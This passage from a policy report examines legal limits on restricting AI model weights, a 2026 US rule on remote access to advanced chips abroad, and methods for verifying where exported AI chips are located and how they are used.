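A US rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. No court appears to have decided whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents are about encryption, which the US government tried to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish his paper or source code for Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. He sued and won, and in 1999 an appeals court also ruled for him, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. That opinion is the best-known precedent for treating code as speech, but it has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges.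 The government let Bernstein publish before they ruled.

Other courts still followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. So the government might be able to restrict weights even if they are speech.

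Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much further from speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation.

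Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* agrees that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a good claim to the strongest protection. Rozenshtein's argument seems better for weights that people download simply to run. It is less convincing for weights that researchers publish so others can check their findings, since publishing them is part of how researchers communicate.

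Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear and argues that any licensing system should contain First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said that the board must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and that the board must prove the film is unprotected.

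The existing export system, with its private letters and limited judicial review, would do badly by these standards. A licence for publishing weights would be much easier to defend if it came with published criteria and a deadline.

A ban on Chinese weights might also conflict with Americans' having some right to receive speech from abroad. In another 1965 case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries. But in January 2025, the court allowed Congress to force the sale or closure of the Chinese-owned app TikTok, mainly because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reason could apply to a chatbot hosted in China, but a downloaded model doesn't have to send data to China.

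### Policy in Washington

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 made restrictions on open models a serious possibility in Washington. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published a letter defending open models. According to the Atlantic Council, the companies wrote that open weights strengthen competition and may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe. Many of the signatories would sell more chips, servers or cloud computing if more companies ran their own models.

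Some supporters of closed models have an interest too. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI and now works for OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. It also points out that the government's complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, both of which the government can punish without restricting publication.

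The administration's main safety measure is voluntary. In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, so outsiders could not check which models it covered. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had given no date for publishing it.

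Most of what is known about open models comes from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies on 4 August that the tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Wired reported eight days later that there was a plan to include open models once they match the strongest closed ones. Both reports may be right, since the second describes a later change.

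Including Chinese models might make little difference. Moonshot is unlikely to give the US government unpublished weights voluntarily, and American officials can test a model without the developer's help once its weights are public. They have done this with DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2. Defenders can learn from these tests what to prepare for, but the tests come too late to prevent the release.

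Congress has considered stronger measures. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China, and the ban would probably cover downloads. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from the same year, would mainly keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

The Commerce Department can already ban some technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating existing copies. That ban was effective because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them.

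### Restricting release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government review of both open and closed models before release. The case is strongest for open models, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The requirement would also be practical to enforce at home, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

An American rule would bind mainly American developers, while Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open models. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing, its citizens could be left with the Chinese alternatives. Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open releases and fine-tuning.

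Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) replies that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. China might also restrict its best models for its own reasons. Thorbecke (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*) reads the draft export rules as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, although it isn't doing so now. A rule could also cover only models clearly more dangerous than the best one already public, much as P worked for closed weights. That would limit the burden on American developers, but one country's restriction would still gain little more than the time it takes a foreign developer to catch up.

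### Duties on hosts and distributors

A government could make hosts verify large customers and keep records for investigators, and make repositories remove models built for crime. Banks already have comparable duties under laws against money laundering. These rules would work best for the largest models, because most customers would rather rent the hardware for them than buy it.

Criminals could move to a host abroad or buy their own server, and smaller models don't need a host. Honest customers would also lose some privacy under the rules. The duties can still be worthwhile without stopping everyone, because a criminal who has to buy a server spends more and leaves other records. For repositories, a narrow duty to remove plainly illegal models seems better than a general duty to judge which models are dangerous, which would push them to delete anything doubtful.

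### The open-weight paradox

According to the argument known as the open-weight paradox, restricting open models can leave a government with less control, because people go on using them where officials can't see. A start-up that now names the Chinese model behind its product would have a reason to hide it after a ban. (Some writers use the phrase for a different puzzle, that export controls on weights exempt the very weights that travel most easily.)

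This argument has some merit, because a ban would worsen the already poor records of which models were built from which. Security researchers might also stop publishing the flaws they find if they had to admit using a banned model.

Officials can see little of how open-weight models are used today, which weakens the argument that a ban would hide that use from them. Most established companies would also obey a ban, so total use would probably fall even if the remaining use became harder to see. The argument is still a good reason not to punish ordinary users, but it is a weaker objection to rules for developers before release, when nobody else has the model.

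### Paying for domestic open models

Governments can also try to replace foreign open models with domestic ones. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in August that the administration wants to support American open-source AI. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, $152 million to build open models for science. A domestic developer has to obey domestic law, and officials can ask it for tests before release.

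Countries without a frontier developer have another reason to want open models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, connects access to them with "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government. After the Fable order, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask how a ban on open weights would affect digital sovereignty and whether a government could implement one.

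Critics can fairly object that a new open model does not remove the old ones. A better model gives criminals something new, and few people may switch to one that isn't better. Supporters can reply that some users would accept a slightly weaker model from a developer they trust. A hospital or a ministry might, particularly if it could also examine the training data. A government that only wants a model nobody can switch off can download Kimi K3 instead of paying for a new one.

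## Computing power located or rented in other countries

Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary trains a large model in a data centre in Malaysia, on chips it rents for a few months from their owner, a firm in Singapore. An American company designed the chips, and a factory in Taiwan made them. The parent company then sells access to the model in Germany. If it also publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so a government worried about the model has a reason to act before training ends.

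A US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The table shows whose law applied to each link in this chain before and after that date.

| Link | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An American company designs the chips | US export controls | No change |
| A factory in Taiwan makes them | Taiwanese law, and US export controls because the factory uses American technology | Little change for an American design, but stricter US checks on designs from China and some other countries |
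| A data centre in Malaysia installs them | Malaysian law, and US export controls, though usually without a licence | A US licence for new deliveries, unless the recipient is American |
| A Singapore firm owns them | Singaporean law on the firm, and US controls on passing the chips on | The firm also needs a US licence if it starts renting enough of them to Chinese companies |
| A Chinese subsidiary rents them | Chinese law on the parent, but no clear US restriction | A US licence above a threshold |
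| The parent sells the model in Germany | The EU AI Act | No change |

Only American law changed. It now affects every link in the chain except the sale in Germany, although the designer is the only American company involved. It doesn't cover the finished model, because the rule that changed the law also formally deleted the US control on model weights.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The US government claims authority over some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover a foreign-made item if it is the immediate product of American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that such an item can have no American parts at all. For an advanced AI chip from Taiwan, the reasoning goes like this:

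1. The factory works from an American design or uses American software and machines, so the chip is a direct product of American technology.
2. The chip is powerful enough to be on BIS's list of advanced computing items.
3. The factory knows that the chip is going somewhere, and since 2025 any destination in the world has been enough.

The chip is then subject to US export controls. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The controls also cover a server built around the chip in another country, such as Mexico.

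In 2020 BIS used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei. That May, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking new orders from Huawei. American officials had no power to enter TSMC's factories, but the company could not make advanced chips without American machines and software.

Other governments have long disputed that the US can regulate people abroad because they hold American goods or technology. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Reagan dropped the measure that November. The European argument is serious, since none of the usual grounds for applying law abroad fits a chip very well. But governments that want American chips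 have mostly accepted the rule in practice.

### How renting became a way around the controls

The US began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still have them delivered to a subsidiary's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which required a licence to send the chips to almost any country for an entity if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

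It could apparently still rent them, because BIS treated cloud computing as a service. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In 2009 this position mainly helped companies that sold ordinary cloud services, and developers did not yet train frontier models on rented servers.

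Southeast Asian countries then began importing chips far out of proportion to the size of their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

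The investment shows that the region became a major supplier of computing power, but not how much of that computing power went to Chinese customers. It also pays for buildings, electricity and ordinary cloud services. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that Western companies own most of the very large data centres in Malaysia and mainly use them for their own needs.

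### The country limits of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to control where the chips went. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- Companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a licence.
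- Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, had a cap. Up to that cap, BIS would normally approve applications.
- A single customer could receive a small quantity each year without a licence.
- Approved companies from the US and allied countries could build data centres in most of the world, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one other country.

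BIS measures these quantities in total processing performance (TPP), a score that rises with a chip's speed. The country cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The yearly allowance for a small customer was 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s.

A cap would have limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia by limiting how much Malaysia had. But it would have restricted honest customers there just as much, and the chipmakers and several governments objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. For the next year and a half, no other rule clearly addressed renting.

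Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about whether BIS still enforced the older control on chips for Chinese subsidiaries. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the rule had moved part of that control to another section of the regulations. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it still enforced the control and told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

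### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect when it was published three days later. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A person needs a licence if all of these conditions hold:

1. The person sends advanced chips or servers to another country, or transfers them within a foreign country.
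2. The chips are going to a data centre, wherever it is.
3. The data centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so.
4. The person knows this, or is aware that it is very likely.

The other countries are Macau and 21 states under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so it doesn't matter if the subsidiary in the example is registered in Singapore. BIS will decide applications case by case.

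BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and work as a unified whole, even if only a digital connection joins them. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold just by dividing a data centre's chips between two buildings. But the rule seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments or to answer customers' requests. If the company connected the sites for a single training run, BIS could argue that they had become linked, though an operator that saw only its own part of the run might not know about the connection.

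National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS expects the seller to find out who the data centre's customers are by obtaining records of the operator's customer checks, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any customer. If the operator can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This presumption is one of the strongest parts of the rule because a company can ordinarily protect itself by not asking questions.

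The checks also extend to a customer's own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule covers a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one or provides models to it. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the checks by using an intermediary, but it could also affect a Singaporean start-up that sells a chatbot to a bank in Shanghai. BIS has not clearly explained how much of the start-up's rented capacity would count towards the threshold.

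A licence can become necessary long after delivery. If the Singapore firm in the example bought its chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

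The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted from these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Recipients with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

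Recommendation systems are an exception. A Chinese social media company can rent any number of chips abroad to choose which videos to show its users, provided it uses them only for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exception depends on someone checking how the company uses them.

The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It therefore would not stop a Chinese company that needs a licence to use the chips in Johor from renting the same chips in Virginia. American authorities could monitor the company much more easily there, but the gap is awkward for a rule meant to keep the computing power from Chinese companies.

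Instead of renting computing power or buying American chips, a Chinese company could design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan. In 2024 investigators found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC had not dealt with Huawei for years. A few months later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required chip factories to check their customers more closely. The rule removes some of the ways a factory could show that a chip was harmless. According to Holland & Knight, one side effect is that Israeli designers of advanced chips can no longer rely on "authorised" designer status, and those without individual approval may have their orders disrupted.

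### What a customer can do below the threshold

The threshold is easier to judge in terms of training time. BIS calculates a chip's score from its maximum speed:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits in each number)

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A cluster therefore needs 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed 12 million TPP.

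For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips never work at full speed throughout a training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable assumption is 40%, since Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. That leaves 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

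10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

The same speed gives these times for other amounts of training:

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The largest K2 model | 2.4 × 10^24 | About 3 months |
| The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 1 year |
| The largest Chinese training run by October 2026, as Epoch AI estimates it | 2 × 10^25 | About 2 years |
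| The threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

A developer that used 8-bit arithmetic could finish in about half the time if its chips stayed equally busy, and DeepSeek has trained large models largely in this way. The threshold is stricter for newer chips because BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest score, and Nvidia built its latest chips to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Only 223 B300s are needed to exceed the threshold, though they do roughly a third less 16-bit work than 758 H100s.

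The threshold doesn't prevent a Chinese company from training a good model abroad, but it makes training a frontier model very slow. A model that took a year to train would be behind the frontier by the time it was finished. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025 had rented about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, they had about 38 million TPP, more than three times what the rule now allows without a licence.

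Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 B300s for hosting Kimi K3, and three groups of that size come to about 10.4 million TPP. A Chinese developer could therefore serve some foreign customers from an overseas data centre without a licence, and could do the same with other operators.

The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a small customer to import each year. Whether it is too low depends on what the US government wants to prevent. It is low enough to affect medium-sized companies that have no prospect of building a frontier model, and they will probably submit many of the licence applications.

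### Whether BIS had the authority

Lawyers question whether Congress has given BIS the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the export statute to remote access. The bill has not become law. BIS's support for it suggests that the agency did not already have this power.

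The rule's authorship has added to the doubts. According to the official announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. This suggests disagreement inside the government, although a rule isn't unlawful just because another department drafted it.

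BIS seems to have a strong legal position when someone ships a chip to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies. The chip crosses a border, and export controls have always depended partly on what the recipient will do with an item. The rule also differs in this way from the Fable order, which concerned answers to prompts.

BIS's legal case is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and their owner accepts a Chinese customer. The chips don't move, but the regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS can argue that the chips have a new one. It can't make that argument about a data centre that simply continues an old contract, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a data centre would be breaking. BIS can still threaten to cut off future deliveries, because it can refuse to license the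 next shipment without proving that the old contract was illegal.

A court might never decide the question, because the limits on judicial review that Legion LegalTech faced over the Fable order would apply here too. A data centre that depends on American chips also has good reason not to sue the agency that licenses them. Companies can send BIS objections until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

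### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS also claims that some of the renting had been illegal since 2023. In its view, the old control on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered chips sent to a data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the centre's computing power remotely. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

The wording gives the claim some support. If a Singapore firm buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them, it is fairly natural to say that the firm bought them for that company. BIS's 2009 opinion doesn't directly contradict this, because it concerned providing computing power as a service, not shipping chips to the data centre.

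But hardly anyone seems to have understood the control this way. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that data centres could legally supply Chinese technology companies before 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of the past "contestable". The text of the 2023 control also doesn't include the test of more than half a data centre's computing power.

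A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company that had relied on the published opinions, since American law requires fair notice of what is forbidden. Companies can still be frightened into settling the claim, because civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, and some of these transactions involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The claim could also discourage openness, because an operator that now applies for a licence has to describe the service it has been providing.

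### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's government quickly accepted the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, and Amir Hamzah said "We will comply". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements.

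The government had little choice. BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or blacklisting. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders reassessing the risks. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the country's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of current construction. That would be noticeable but hardly a crisis for an economy that was growing by more than 5%.

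Malaysia will find it difficult to comply. The trade ministry does not know which Chinese companies use Malaysian data centres, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators have never had to tell it, and many have promised their customers confidentiality. Some provide only the building, power and cooling, so they may not know who uses the computers inside. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import, but the government does not expect to present its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027, which may well be after the 90 days run out.

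Malaysia is writing a disclosure law largely so that companies there can meet an American requirement. The US gets information that its officials could not easily collect, and Malaysia pays for most of the work. Malaysia may also benefit, since its government knows little about an industry that uses a lot of the country's electricity.

Singapore's response was more guarded. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, promised to investigate companies that violate Singapore's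 laws but did not promise to enforce American ones.

That distinction affects the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. US officials are investigating whether it helped others evade export controls, which it denies. The Singaporean police are looking into false declarations about servers. A company that honestly declared its chips and rented them to a Chinese customer might have broken the American rule without committing an offence in Singapore.

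Singaporean companies also have a complaint about unequal treatment. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* quotes Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, as saying that two companies in the same building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are. Singtel, the national telecoms company, runs an AI service mostly for public bodies and researchers. It may need a US licence to add chips, while an American competitor in Singapore needs only a supplier that files monthly reports, though Singtel expects the effect to be minimal. A preference for American companies is hard to justify purely as a precaution against diversion, since an American parent doesn't guarantee that a local subsidiary checks its customers carefully.

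### China and the supply of Chinese chips

China's foreign ministry objected to the rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", and the Chinese government could also punish companies that comply with it. In May 2025, after the US warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the Chinese commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. If it took the same position on remote access, an operator in Malaysia would risk punishment in China if it cancelled a Chinese contract, and the loss of its American chip supply if it didn't. Most operators would probably still obey the US, because they can find other customers more easily than other chips.

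Critics of export controls argue that Chinese companies will switch to Chinese chips, and that their orders will help Huawei improve its products until the US has no leverage left. Some evidence supports this. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Data centres outside China might also switch. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

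Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is currently difficult, particularly for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into technical failures and gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei also can't easily make more chips when demand rises, because it can't use TSMC's factories and export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. A Huawei Ascend chip that replaces a rented Nvidia chip may therefore be one that another Chinese company would have used.

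The critics' argument seems stronger over five or ten years than over one or two. Chinese companies rented Nvidia's chips abroad because they preferred them, so losing access should hurt these companies at first. If remote access supplied about a quarter of China's AI computing capacity, as the Institute for Progress forecast, China could not replace all of it at once. But a Chinese chipmaker that used to be unsure of its market now has customers with fewer alternatives.

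In January 2026 the American government weakened its own rule in one respect. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began considering applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A Chinese company that can't rent chips in Malaysia might therefore be allowed to buy some of them at home, where American officials would find it much harder to see how the company used them.

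## Checking how chips in another country are used

A US licence can limit how many chips a data centre in Malaysia rents to Chinese companies, but American officials have no right to enter it and count them. To enforce the limit, they have to learn where the chips are, who uses them and sometimes what for, since the rule exempts recommendation systems.

### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many advanced chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

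The documented cases are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through regional routes between 2022 and 2025. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth in about eight months.

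In the largest case, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro were indicted in March 2026. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 13,600 chips. If the allegation is true, one network moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate for all smugglers in 2024, so that estimate is probably too low for 2025.

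Nvidia called the known diversion of its chips "insignificant" in October 2026. It has an interest in saying so, but even 140,000 chips would be a small share of the millions it sells. They would matter much more to a Chinese developer that can't buy them legally.

### Identifying the customer

Cloud companies already know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A government can require them to find out who owns a customer and to report the largest users. It can also require them to compare a customer's order with the customer's ordinary business. That comparison might have raised questions about the drinks company that reportedly sold Nvidia servers for use in Qingyang.

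These checks identify the company that signed the contract, which may be acting for another company. A customer can also divide its work among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have split the training into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, and no single provider would have seen a large run.

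Providers can guess what a customer is doing without reading its data, because AI training produces a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

### Inspections

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with export records. This shows which chips were there that day, unless someone has prepared for the visit. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put non-working replicas in place of servers that had gone to China and covered them with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They recommend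 that the company name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check the credentials of the people they meet. They also recommend that inspectors make sure the servers run.

BIS has too few staff to visit every site. It could inspect by video, though an operator might fake the footage with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or trade office. If a tenth of an operator's chips were missing, 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Removing a few chips would not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty ones. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and the host government would have to tolerate the arrangement.

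### Estimating location from signal delay

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server then works out the greatest possible distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × speed of the signal

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal's round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds, it has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Someone trying to cheat could use a radio link, which carries signals at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond and would raise the limit to about 1,500 kilometres.

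Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the border in Johor. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer over fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan, but it could come from either Johor or Kuala Lumpur.

Even a chip that is where its owner says it is sometimes answers slowly. If the server accepts answers that take up to 25 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan with a fast private line will pass. *5G CATS* (2026) estimates that each extra millisecond of allowed delay can hide about 100 kilometres of fibre. It proposes timing chips over a fast type of 5G connection. In simulation, this method rejected every attempt to relay answers over 300 kilometres. The time limit matters even more near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there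 could rule out China only if the chip answered within about 1.5 milliseconds.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports useful but imprecise results from a test on a rented chip. The measured delays ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. The chip's operator wasn't trying to cheat, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who was.

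Location verification is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a basic scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same research, put the servers alone at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which would still be trivial for Nvidia. But a chip has to be switched on and connected to respond, so the method can't track it while it sits in a warehouse or travels by ship. It also can't show who is using the chip.

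### Signed reports from the chip

The signature in the delay test comes from a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The same key can sign a report on the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. Nvidia offers this firmware check in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service generally available since May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends the signed report to Nvidia, which compares it with expected values and returns a pass or fail.

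Passing this check shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. The replicas in the Super Micro case would fail, because a sticker can carry a serial number but not a secret key. But Nvidia supports these reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million case, can use the monitoring service but not this check.

A smuggler is unlikely to install the program, so missing reports are the most useful sign. If an operator bought 5,000 chips and only 3,000 report, an inspector knows which 2,000 to ask about. That requires a register of who owns each chip, which BIS doesn't have.

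### Showing what the chips computed

Confidential computing isolates a program and its data inside a chip so that even the owner of the server can't read them. The chip can then sign a statement about which program ran. A developer could use this to prove that it had carried out a safety test, for example, without revealing the model's weights. The technology works best on one chip or a single server, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips. It can also make checks harder, because customers can use it to stop a cloud company from looking inside their programs.

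Training records would let an inspector confirm a whole run:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them.
2. It gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy, so that it can't change the copies later.
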